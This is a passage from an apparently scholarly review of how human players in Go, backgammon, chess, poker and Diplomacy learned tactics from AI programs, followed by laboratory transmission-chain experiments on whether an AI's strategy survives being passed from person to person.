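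The quality gap between novel moves and other moves also narrowed. Before the engines, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09, because novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to explore, and that exploring made them better. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that players learned good new moves from engines and played them.

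A player can do that by memorising the engine's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's, but the other 60% improved as well. So did moves made just after an opponent had departed from the engine's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Play between moves 21 and 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence found in no earlier game, so players could not have memorised the right moves.

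These tests rule out the crudest kind of memorising, in which a player reproduces an engine's whole game move by move. People have also long studied Go by memorising corner sequences, and the tests are less able to rule this out, because a corner can be familiar even when the board as a whole is new. Beheim gives the example of two games, played in 1916 and 2017, that share a well-known five-move sequence. It begins at move 8 in one game and move 10 in the other, with different stones elsewhere on the board. Similarly, someone who has memorised the new version of the 3-3 invasion can play it on a board that nobody has ever seen.

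A player who departed from KataGo's choice was not necessarily thinking independently. Professionals in 2018 were studying Leela Zero and other engines, and a move learned from one of these would count as different whenever KataGo preferred another. Players still need judgement to decide which corner to invade and when, and the gains after an opponent's unexpected move suggest that they had acquired some. But the records aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement came from judgement and how much from memorising better sequences.

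### Four centuries of first moves

Beheim studied a much longer period and found a much smaller effect. He analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, leaving out every game that involved a program, and recorded only Black's first move and White's reply. These two moves give some information about later play, because games that share them tend to resemble each other for the first 50 moves. If mirror images and rotations are counted as the same, there are 16,902 possible ways to play the first two moves. Players in the database have used 256 of them, and the eight most popular account for 90% of games.

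To see how fast openings were changing, Beheim compared each period with the one before, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *p* be an opening's share of games in the earlier period, *q* its share in the later one, and *m* the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the openings. The divergence is 0 if every opening has the same share in both periods, and 1 if the two periods have no opening in common.

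Suppose there are only two openings, A and B. In the first year, each appears in half of all games. In the second year, A rises to 80% and B falls to 20%, so their two-year averages are 65% and 35%. The first year contributes about 0.034 to the divergence and the second about 0.039, for a total of 0.07. If the shares stay the same in the third year, the divergence between the second and third years is 0 because nothing has changed, even though A is still as popular as it was.

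In the real games, divergence jumped in 2018 and then returned to the levels seen before AlphaGo. As the example shows, the drop means that openings stopped changing so quickly, not that players went back to their old ones.

Beheim's stronger evidence for a modest effect is that the main families of openings are the same as before AlphaGo. The variety of first moves grew only moderately after 2016, whereas it grew enormously in the 1930s, when young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically new openings. Beheim also mapped games by their first 50 moves and found no new clusters in the AI era. He thinks openings changed little partly because people had already found good ones. Programs that taught themselves without any human games arrived at much the same first moves as professionals.

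The first two moves, however, reveal little about what the other researchers measured. White could in principle invade a corner with the second move of the game, but even Ke Jie's very early invasion came with Black's second stone, which is the third move. Every professional could have adopted the tactic without changing the first two moves. Beheim also checked moves three to five and found a similar spike and return. Those moves would include only the very earliest invasions, and a drop in divergence would again be compatible with players continuing to use them.

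His map of the first 50 moves covers more of the game, but its clusters mostly follow the first few moves. A new way of finishing a corner sequence would probably not create a new cluster, even if it greatly improved a player's chances of winning. Beheim's findings therefore do not really conflict with those of Shin and colleagues, because professionals kept starting games in familiar ways and improved the moves that followed.

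### A change that began before AlphaGo

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a change in style across the whole board. Players can handle each fight separately in some positions, but in others several groups of stones are still unsettled and a single move affects many of them. Cerioli and colleagues call this interdependence "tension".

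To calculate tension, they had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each part of the board, then placed an extra stone at random and looked at how the predictions changed. Two groups, or a group and a contested area, have a strong link if the extra stone tends to shift the predictions for both. Links are also stronger for groups that are close together or nearly captured. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many groups and areas depend on one another at once. Two groups with a link of strength 1 give a tension of 1. Three groups all linked at that strength give a tension of 2, or about 1.4 if the two outer groups are linked only to the middle one.

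The researchers measured tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, started rising after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its earlier level. After 2016, tension in professional games was close to that in Leela Zero's games, which was only slightly higher around the middle of the game.

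Better play alone would not explain this, because among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners' games are tense because they crowd their stones together in messy local fights. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from engines to leave more of the board unsettled and to manage it all at once. But recent professionals also play slightly more often in contact with their opponents' stones than their predecessors did, and the number of captured stones has risen. Both patterns are also typical of beginners' games, so some of the increase in tension may come from fiercer local fighting.

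The early start is harder to attribute to AI. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with an earlier generation of programs, such as Crazy Stone, which chose moves by simulating many random continuations. But if players choose whom to copy by their success, as in success-biased copying, it is hard to see why a champion would have imitated programs that were still much weaker than professionals. Online play is a more likely cause. Beheim describes how Go servers let people in different countries play and teach each other in real time from the early 1990s on, and finds that openings were already changing faster before AlphaGo.

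Whatever the cause, tension had already been rising for about eight years by 2016, so anyone who compared only the averages before and after that year would give AlphaGo too much credit. The peak after AlphaGo's victory suggests that engines added to the trend, but the four-year periods are too long to show whether tension rose in 2016, when people had only AlphaGo's games, or in 2018, when they had their own engines.

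### Convergence on the engines and on one another

Professionals have come to play more like engines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed human games from the last 300 years. The program chose the same move as the human player more and more often over that time, and agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. AI can't explain the slow earlier rise, which began long before there was an engine to copy.

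Players can all move closer to an engine without becoming more like one another, if the engine plays in varied ways or each player learns something different from it. There is less evidence that they have also become more alike. According to Cerioli and colleagues, a second study by Choi and others, *The dual edges of AI* (2025), links AI to convergence on fewer patterns. Beheim found that in one popular family of openings, in which both players start four lines from each edge in neighbouring corners, the number of common continuations rose after Go moved online and fell again in the AI era.

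This convergence is compatible with the rise in novelty, because novelty compares a game with all the games before it, while convergence concerns how much games of the same period resemble one another. If everybody drops a dozen old corner sequences for the same two new ones, play becomes both more novel and less varied. Shin and colleagues' measure of novelty also depends on the exact order of moves, so two players who reach the same position by different routes can both count as having done something new.

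Players can become more alike without AI. In Beheim's data, the variety of first moves fell from about 1985 to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Over the same decades, many small communities of players merged into a few very large ones. In a large, well-connected community, a good opening quickly reaches everyone, and players stop using the alternatives. The arrival of engines slightly reversed the loss of variety in the first two moves, at least for a while.

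### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes it as an attempt to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help, and says that AI has greatly influenced how he plays. Even so, he could not expect to win on equal terms, and he started each game with two extra stones on the board, an advantage of roughly 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

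He lost the first game badly after KataGo played an early move he had not expected, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. For the second game, he chose a long corner sequence known as Mi's flying knife, which fills a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less open space in which to catch up. A player who has studied such a sequence also does not have to work out every move during the game. He said afterwards that his plan for the opening had succeeded.

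KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, when the stones were in an arrangement he could not have studied beforehand, so he had to rely on his own reading of the board. He said that for a time he thought he was losing, but he calmed himself, found the right move, and won by four and a half points. Two days later he won the third game by eleven and a half points and won the match.

The second game shows why memorising is so hard to separate from understanding. Shin Jinseo chose a prepared sequence to shrink the part of the board where KataGo could outplay him, and then had to defend the resulting position without help. An archive would record the opening and the later moves in the same way. His choice also depended on his opponent. 羊城晚报 notes that when an engine starts a fight or ignores a group in danger, people assume it has already worked out the consequences, so they avoid fights they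 might accept against a human. His play against KataGo is therefore an uncertain guide to how he plays against people.

The match is weak evidence of how much humans have improved since 2016. It lasted only three games, and no champion from before AlphaGo played KataGo with the same handicap, so Lee Sedol might have done as well with two extra stones, or much worse.

### Who learned from whom

Game records show clearly when a profession changed, but they are much less informative about how tactics passed from one player to another. Several independent analyses place the main improvement in the years after free engines appeared, and the military comparison makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. Shin and colleagues write that their findings suggest innovative thinking can spread "from machines to humans and among humans themselves". There is good support for the spread from machines to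 humans, but their analysis does not test the spread among humans, because it never traces a move from one person to the next.

Professionals certainly had the opportunity to learn the new tactics from each other. High-level players usually go over a game together afterward, and Beheim treats the network of who played whom as a map of how ideas might travel. A researcher could use such a network to see whether players tended to adopt early corner invasions soon after facing an opponent who used them. That pattern would still be ambiguous, since both players could have seen the idea on their own engines that month. Anyone could download an engine from late 2017, so there was soon no group of professionals whose only possible source for the new tactics was other people.

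Players on military service did not improve, even though their colleagues were using the new ideas in public tournaments. Older players improved more slowly than younger ones, though they presumably had plenty of chances to face and study their younger rivals. Both findings suggest that watching other people use an engine's ideas is a poor substitute for using the engine. The evidence is weak, because soldiers may have seen few of those games and older players may find any new style difficult to learn. But it does count against the assumption that a useful tactic will spread easily between people once some of them have learned it from an AI.

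Records of moves also can't show when professionals stopped looking down on early corner invasions, because a player who still thinks the move is greedy may use it to win games.

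## Backgammon, chess and poker players who learned from programs

Backgammon experts gave up a standard opening more than twenty years before AlphaGo, because of evidence from a program. The game's two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player can't land on a point that holds two or more of the opponent's checkers, but can land on a lone checker, which "hits" it and sends it back to the start.

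### A new opening in backgammon

TD-Gammon, a neural network created by Tesauro, learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting with random moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how it changed the way experts play opening rolls such as 4-1.

The disagreement was over how to play the 1. For about thirty years, nearly every expert used it to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, which players call slotting. If the opponent fails to hit this exposed checker, the player can add a second one next turn and form a valuable block. But 15 of the 36 possible rolls hit the checker, which then has to travel most of the track again. The alternative, splitting, uses the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. It builds nothing immediately, but a checker hit there loses little ground because it has hardly started its journey. Experts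 faced the same choice with 2-1 and 5-1.

In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon that included its analysis of two plays, slotting and splitting. The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times after each candidate move, with different dice, and compares the average results. Splitting came out ahead. A few top players tried it and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

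These experts learned from a program that was weaker than the best players. The first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best, and Robertie thought it would lose to such players by 0.2 to 0.25 points per game. But a rollout let people judge a move separately from the strength of the player who recommended it. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made a play that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon later rated a different play higher, and its rollout showed that play to be better by nearly a tenth of a point. Most experts accepted the result.

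Nobody could reliably have found such a small advantage through experience. If the result of a game typically differs from the average by 1.3 points, the average of 100 games would typically be off by 0.13 points, which is more than the advantage. The average of 10,000 games would be off by only 0.013 points.

A few tournament wins were therefore poor evidence that splitting was better, and players who copied the winners were probably relying on the winners' reputations. Others may have read Robertie's article. Tesauro's account is testimony, since he gives no counts of opening moves, and he had an obvious interest in the program's influence. However, he was well informed and is unlikely to have been mistaken about such a complete change.

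### Chess computers as practice partners

The first chess computers that people could buy were weak, but they were always available for a game. In *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka studied whether practising with them made people better at playing other people. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but a Western trade embargo on electronics helped keep them out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. The study covers more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

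Simply comparing Western players before and after 1977 would have been misleading, because chess knowledge was improving anyway. Gaessler and Piezunka instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (West after − West before) − (Soviet after − Soviet before).

Suppose the average Western rating rose from 2,200 to 2,230 while the average Soviet rating rose from 2,300 to 2,319. Western players gained 30 points, but they would probably have gained 19 of those without computers, which leaves 11 points as the effect of computers. The Soviet players' higher starting rating doesn't matter, but the method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without computers.

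The actual estimate was also about 11 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. An 11-point advantage raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%, counting a draw as half a win. This small effect is an average over everyone in a region that had chess computers, including people who never used one, so the effect on regular users was presumably larger.

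Ratings in the two regions followed similar trends before 1977, diverged while only the West had computers, and converged again after 1989. The convergence is harder to interpret because the fall of the Iron Curtain changed much else for Soviet players, including their access to foreign tournaments and books. However, only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time gained, as one would expect if the gains came from practising with it. The gains were also larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. Early machines always opened the same way with White, so their owners usually played White themselves and should have improved more with it. Western players' moves did improve more with White than with Black, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

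Practising with computers also had a drawback. Players with access to them were less successful at turning an opponent's serious mistakes into wins. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the fact that computers never get tired or distracted, which gives people little practice at exploiting lapses of concentration.

The players kept their improvement in tournaments, where they had no computer, which is good evidence of carryover. It doesn't show that they learned tactics new to chess, since a practice partner can also make people better at familiar ones.

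Stronger engines later helped the best players too. Bilalic and Vaci, in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and found two marked improvements, one when personal computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s and another with neural-network engines. Engines had already been beating every human for years before they used neural networks, but players still doubted their advice in some positions, particularly closed ones, where blocked pawns make long-term plans more important than immediate threats. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), this doubt almost vanished after September 2020, when the free engine Stockfish began using a neural network, and players started trying to understand the engine's choices instead. The paper has no data on who used engines, and the pandemic had interrupted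 in-person play at the time, so other changes in how people prepared could explain part of the improvement it measured.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games, beat Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. People looked through its games for new ideas, but they probably noticed mainly those that resembled ideas they already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for ideas inside the program itself in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

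AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Its search also compares the line of play it prefers with inferior ones. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a set of weights **v** that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the inferior line at every step *t*:

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻,

where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the lists of numbers for the preferred and inferior lines. Among the weights that met this condition, they chose those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. For example, if the lists at one step were (3, 1) and (1, 1), only the first number would distinguish the two lines, so the second would get no weight.

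This produced many candidate concepts, some familiar and some that applied to only one position. To find those that could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games described them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

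The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
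|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into a pawn move that weakened the king's defences, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. AlphaZero could then sacrifice its queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if the pawn hadn't moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

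The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%, but nearly half of the extra correct answers came from one person. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one easy puzzle could make a large difference, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random.

The experiment also had no control group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might do better simply by looking for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A second group that studied equally surprising solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts would have shown how much of the gain came from this. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests that the grandmasters may already have known the ideas and scored low at first because AlphaZero calculates better. The experiment therefore only makes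 it plausible that experts can learn an AI's ideas from examples, without a verbal explanation. It did not test whether they remembered the ideas or used them in tournaments.

### Bluffing and bet sizes in poker

In poker, players bet on cards that their opponents can't see. Anyone who doesn't match a bet must fold and give up the pot, so a player with bad cards can win by betting as if they were good. Poker resembles bargaining more than chess does, because a tactic can work by misleading another person.

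Professional poker players now study with solvers, programs that approximate a strategy no opponent can exploit. *PokerBench* (2025) gives the example of an exploitable player who goes all-in, betting every chip, only with a pair of aces, the best starting hand. Opponents who notice will fold, and the aces will win very little. The player should also go all-in with some other hands and sometimes hold back with aces.

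The right amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet. Suppose the pot contains *P*, and a player makes a final bet of *B* with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls, or matches the bet, risks *B* to win *P* + *B*. If a share *q* of these bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

*q*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *q*)*B*,

which is zero when *q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). A bet the size of the pot should therefore be a bluff one time in three, and a bet of twice the pot 40% of the time. If the player bluffs more often than this, the opponent can profit by always calling. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold.

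People understood the principle long before solvers existed. New Savanna's *It seems that AI has solved poker* (2022) quotes a New York Times Magazine article on how the mathematician John von Neumann derived it from a simplified game in which players bet on secret numbers. Solvers let players apply it to real hands. Slashdot's *How AI Conquered Poker* quotes another passage from the article, in which the professional Jason Koon looks up how to play an ace and a queen in one situation. The solver recommends betting nothing 39% of the time, 30% of the pot 51% of the time, and 70% of the pot the rest of the time.

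The overbet, a bet larger than the pot, is the clearest example of a tactic that professionals adopted from a program. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player poker. Its developers had not programmed it to bluff, and one of them told Fortune (2017) that bluffing was part of the strategy the algorithm computed from the rules. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Noam Brown, who led the work, on the program's unusual bets. With $100 in the pot, a person might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. By the formula above, almost half of such bets can be bluffs. Brown recalled professionals with the second-best possible hand struggling for five minutes over whether to call.

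Strong poker players had long avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players, who made them for no reason. Brown says that after the match against the AI, the professionals named overbets as one of the main things they would use more, and that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

All of this evidence is testimony, and Brown was describing the influence of his own program, but players give similar accounts. Koon learned from a solver that bets of two or three times the pot are sometimes correct. In Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, the professional Jason Les credits the commercial tools PioSOLVER and PokerSnowie with making players bet more aggressively, so Libratus was probably not the only source of the change.

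Public data on the hands people play would help show when overbets became common and who used them first, but *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) was still proposing an open database like the ones chess players have. Betting records alone would show how often people made overbets, but not whether they bluffed in the right proportion, because players rarely reveal their cards after an opponent folds.

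Professional poker players learned from programs to bluff more effectively, but they did not become more willing to deceive people in any sense that matters outside poker. Everyone at the table already accepted bluffing, so the change in their play is poor evidence about what people would do where others expect them to be honest.

### What players could learn and keep

These cases differ in how easily people can see that a tactic is better and how easily they can learn it, which are two of the three conditions for a lasting change. In backgammon, a rollout showed the advantage of splitting within hours, and a player could remember it as a one-line rule. The early corner invasion in Go is nearly as easy to remember, though using it well takes more judgement. AlphaZero's chess ideas are harder to learn, and one grandmaster called one of them "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution.

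Poker players can't easily tell from results whether a tactic works, because a correct bluff still loses whenever the opponent calls. A solver can provide evidence that it works, but the solver's strategy is too large to memorise. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy* reports that professionals memorise the answers for simple and common situations. Even then, a player has to choose between actions at random in the right proportions, and *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) mentions using a marker on a chip to do so. Card Player reports that major poker sites have banned several well-known professionals for using tools such as solvers during play instead of relying on memory.

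Professionals also depart from a solver's strategy on purpose. The strategy protects them against a perfect opponent, but real opponents make mistakes, and *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) argues that the largest profits come from spotting and exploiting those mistakes. A player who has learned the solver's strategy may therefore use it mainly as a starting point.

People sometimes reject a tactic they understand and believe to be effective. In the board game Diplomacy, players command European powers before the First World War. Meta built a program called Diplodocus for a version in which players can't talk to each other. It often played Germany as a naval power, sending fleets towards Scandinavia and leaving its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a related program, told Dharna and colleagues that he had adopted some of Diplodocus's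 habits, such as pushing into safer territory when under attack instead of defending his home cities. But he would not play the full German opening. He suspected it would improve his average result, but he hated the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

Zijlstra judged that the opening met all three conditions, and he could have played it without the program. But it depended on trusting another player. It had worked because most people playing France saw a naval Germany as no threat and left it alone, and they might stop doing so if the opening became common.

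## Laboratory experiments on passing an AI's strategy from person to person

Game records rarely show whether a player learned a new tactic from a program or from another person. In a laboratory, researchers control what each participant sees. They can show an AI's moves to one group, let a second group see only what the first group did, and continue until participants are learning from people who never saw the AI.

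These experiments use a design that psychologists call a transmission chain. Each group, or "generation", does a task after watching the group before it, and may finish within minutes. If people still use a strategy several generations after the AI has left, they either learned it from earlier generations or discovered it themselves. To tell which, researchers also run chains that never include an AI.

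Anything unusual tends to disappear as it passes from person to person along a chain. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, drawings and stories passed on this way end up much the same however they started, because they drift towards what people find natural. In a 1961 estimation experiment, people working for the researchers gave implausible answers early in a chain, and the influence of those answers soon faded. An AI's strategy faces the same pressure if it goes against people's habits.

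### How people keep a difficult method alive

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied which strategies people preserve when no AI is involved. Each of the 3,450 participants had to sort six pictures into a hidden correct order. They could compare any two pictures, which swapped places if they were in the wrong order, and they earned more for using fewer comparisons.

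The researchers ran 20 populations for 12 generations. The first generation worked alone. In half of the populations, later participants saw the scores of eight people from the previous generation and chose up to three to learn from. In the other half, they did not see scores. Each population in one half shared its first generation with a population in the other half, so both started with the same ideas.

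Two methods became far more common than the rest. In selection sort, a person compares the first picture with each of the others, then the second with each one after it, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons and is easy to describe. In gnome sort, a person compares neighbouring pictures from left to right. Whenever two pictures swap, the person follows the one that moved left until it stops swapping, then returns to where they were. This takes only five comparisons if the pictures are already in order, and about 11 on average from a random start. But each step depends on the result of the last, so people find gnome sort harder to explain and learn.

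Only 13% of the people who worked alone used gnome sort. When learners could not see scores, the easier method dominated nine of ten populations by the last four generations. When they could choose whom to learn from, gnome sort dominated eight of ten populations, and more than half of the participants in the final two generations used it.

About 65% of the people who watched a high scorer did not become high scorers. Gnome sort survived because so many people tried to copy it that some succeeded, and the next generation then picked out those few. A follow-up experiment found that complex methods spread mainly through demonstrations, although written descriptions helped. This is encouraging for learning from machines, which often show people good moves without explaining them.

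### An algorithm whose moves people dropped

The first of these experiments to include an AI, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, had a discouraging result. In it, 177 people looked for the best eight-move route around a map of six locations. Each move gained or lost between 20 and 140 points, and players could see the whole map. People tend to stop considering a route once they notice a large loss on it, even if it leads to bigger gains. The researchers built an algorithm with the opposite tendency and adjusted it to perform about as well as a person overall.

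The experiment used 800 maps, with two chains of eight players on each. One chain was all human, and in the other the algorithm played second. Every later player watched the previous player's route, saw its score, and then had 15 seconds to enter a route on the same map. On half of the maps, avoiding large losses led to worse results, so these were the maps where people had something to learn from the algorithm.

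On those maps, the person directly after the algorithm in the chain scored about 31 points more than people with no algorithm before them. The next person scored about 13 points more, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People later in the chain had no advantage.

Players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from people whose routes scored equally well. Distrust of machines can't explain this, because the researchers never told players whether a human or an algorithm had gone before them. Players in the all-human chains also copied less from routes with more large losses, so they were apparently rejecting good routes because of the large losses in them.

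### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Some of the same researchers later designed the puzzle experiment mentioned in earlier sections and published the final version in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. Brinkmann and colleagues again used networks in which people had to accept losses to do well, but they changed almost everything about how people learned.

A small invented network with the same payoffs shows why accepting early losses can raise a player's total score. A player starts at point S and makes ten moves. Moving between S and T earns 200 points in either direction. Moving from S to U loses 50 points, as does moving from U to V and from V to W. Moving between W and X earns 400 points in either direction.

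| Moves made | Total from going back and forth between S and T | Total from taking the three losses first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −50 |
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 650 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The second route is behind for six moves but ends well ahead. Players could see only the links leading out of their current point, so at S they would have had to choose between gaining 200 and losing 50 without seeing the 400s further on. A player who gave up after two losses would have learned only that losses lead to more losses.

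The real networks had 12 points and 30 links, but the most a player could earn was still 2,000 by always taking the biggest visible reward and 2,650 by accepting early losses. The difference was often larger. In Brinkmann and colleagues' example network, the first approach earns 1,600 and the second earns 2,650. No participant saw the same network in two different trials, so they needed a general rule rather than a memorised route.

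The machine players learned the rule by trial and error, playing 20,000 practice games on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. They settled on the short-sighted approach at first and found the better one later. In the same time, people in the first generation practised on six networks.

The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. From the second generation on, everybody was human and followed the same steps:

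1. They practised alone on two networks.
2. They saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, drawn at random, and chose one as a model.
3. On each of four networks, they watched the model's moves, repeated them, tried the network themselves and saw how they had done.
4. They solved four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from recordings of these.

Participants knew that some of the models might be machines, but not which ones. They also wrote down their strategy, which the next generation never saw.

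In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. They were probably just choosing by score, since 86.7% of all learners in the experiment chose the highest scorer available. The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of these 15 populations. In the other six, somebody learned it directly from a machine, but it died out before the end.

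The written answers suggest that people had understood the strategy. In each generation of the populations that started with machines, about 30% to 50% of people described deliberately accepting losses. Almost nobody did in the all-human populations, except in the one where somebody had discovered the strategy. But at least half of each generation did not describe it, even though by the last generation every player's chain of models led back to a machine. Having an AI among one's cultural ancestors is therefore weak evidence of having learned anything from it.

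The benefit may also have shrunk as the strategy passed between people. The first generation to learn from machines scored about 405 points more than the same generation in the all-human populations. Three generations later, the advantage was about 229 points. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 72 to 407, so the apparent decline could be due to chance. Five generations are too few to show whether the advantage would have levelled off or disappeared.

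Brinkmann and colleagues used a simulation to follow a strategy for longer, through 20 generations of 20 agents. Agents representing people had ten attempts at discovering something and tried the better strategy only 1% of the time. Five machine agents in the first generation had between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, and in some runs they were equally likely to try either strategy. More attempts and less bias both helped the machines find strategies that people would have missed, and later generations often kept them. But a strategy died out if it was too hard to copy, or if agents couldn't tell who was doing well because scores were noisy or the agents gave them too little attention. In an earlier simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the machines' lasting effect disappeared when agents chose whom to copy at random.

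Simulated agents always used the better strategy once they learned it, so the simulation leaves out people like Markus Zijlstra, who refused to play a program's Diplomacy opening.

### Why the two experiments had different results

The most obvious difference is that people in the later experiment could choose whom to copy. In the 2022 chains, each player saw only one previous player, so the algorithm's solution was lost if that player had ignored it. Even if half of all players had copied the solution successfully, the chance of its passing through all six people after the algorithm would have been only 1 in 64. In the later experiment, each generation had eight people who might learn the strategy, and the next generation could seek out whoever had succeeded.

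People also had more opportunity to learn a rule in the later experiment. They watched the same model solve four networks, repeated its moves and got feedback before trying new networks alone. In the 2022 experiment, they watched one route on one map, had 15 seconds to respond, and then moved on to a different map with a different previous player. Copying the moves was natural, and a player who didn't copy them had little time to work out why they were good.

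The later machines' advantage was also easier to see. The 2022 algorithm was designed to perform no better than people overall, and it raised the next player's score by only about 31 points on the maps that suited it. The later machines' strategy could score 650 points more than the best short-sighted play.

The two experiments differed in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Thompson and colleagues' results and the simulations suggest that being able to choose a successful model to learn from was important. The 2026 experiment could have tested this directly by assigning models at random in some of the populations with machines, but it didn't.

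### What a puzzle can and can't tell us

Brinkmann and colleagues had to search for a puzzle of the right difficulty. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, but could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves, so the final puzzle lay between these extremes. People preserved the machine's strategy in 9 of 15 populations, which shows that they can do so. Because the puzzle was selected for its difficulty, this result does not show how often they would do so elsewhere.

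Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead authors, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries people can understand might "empower people to develop new skills". The experiment supports this for a skill whose value everyone could see, because participants were shown the exact average score of each player they could learn from, on the same kind of puzzle they were about to solve. A junior negotiator deciding which colleague to learn from doesn't have such scores.

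The puzzle also had a fixed correct answer. Accepting early losses earned more points no matter what anyone else did, so participants never had to consider how another person would react. But the value of a bargaining tactic or a norm usually depends on what other people do.

Participants were strangers working online, so they had no friendships or reputations to protect. Part of each person's bonus depended on how well their learners did, which gave them a reason to teach well. Rivals in the same profession often have the opposite incentive. Half of the participants finished the study in less than 14 minutes, so they had hardly any time to forget the strategy before demonstrating it. The experiment followed the strategy through several generations of participants but did not test whether one person still remembered it a week later.

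Since participants didn't know which demonstrators were machines, their opinions of AI could not affect whom they chose to copy. People using a chatbot or a Go engine know they are using a machine, which could make them more or less willing to copy it.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

People can pick up an AI's errors as well as its discoveries. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.

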